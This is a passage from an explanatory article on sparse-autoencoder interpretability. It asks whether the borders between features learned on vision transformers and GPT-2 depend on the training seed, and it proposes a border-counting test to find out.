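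A small part of Li's data hints at moved borders. Li labelled a feature with an object category if at least half of its activation on patches fell on objects of that category. More than nine in ten features got no label, but both features had one in 30 failing pairs, and the labels agreed in 29 of these. The features in those 29 pairs marked the same kind of object but had different effects. They may have covered different parts of the object, or differed in direction or strength.

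### Unstable features within a stable region

Features that don't recur may still reflect something in the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a language model. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Yet together, the unstable features in each run spanned much the same subspace of activation space. This subspace came from the network, and the seed affected only how the SAE divided it into features.

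In an image, the borders between the arcs of the plate's rim could depend on the seed in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features harmed the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. If this holds in vision, borders between unstable features probably have little effect on the network's output.

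### Measuring the borders directly

Nobody appears to have measured whether the borders between fragments move with the seed for standard SAEs on a vision transformer. Choi and colleagues come closest. They compared three dictionaries for CLIP, apparently trained with ConSDL, on a single ImageNet photograph. For each run, they grouped the patches into ten regions by the similarity of their codes. The regions agreed almost perfectly between runs, scoring 0.97 to 0.98 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. In every run, the regions separated the animals, their handler and the background.

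This suggests that the network determines the broad layout of the codes. It doesn't show whether the network also determines where individual features break off, because each patch had on the order of a hundred active features, and moving one feature's border would hardly change the grouping. A standard SAE with 16 active features could also be much less stable.

Comparing F1 scores between seeds wouldn't answer the question either. A feature can miss a different third of the horse in each run, so its F1 could stay the same while its borders moved.

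A direct test could compare where borders fall in each run, without pairing features between runs. A wall of 6 by 10 patches has 104 pairs of patches that share a side, and a border lies between any such pair whose strongest features differ. If two runs each have 26 borders, about 6 or 7 should coincide by chance. If 20 coincide, the tokens or the shared objective largely determine where the borders fall, whereas if only 7 do, the seed determines it. Repeating the count on MAE, CLIP and DINOv2 would show whether borders are more consistent across seeds in some networks than in others.
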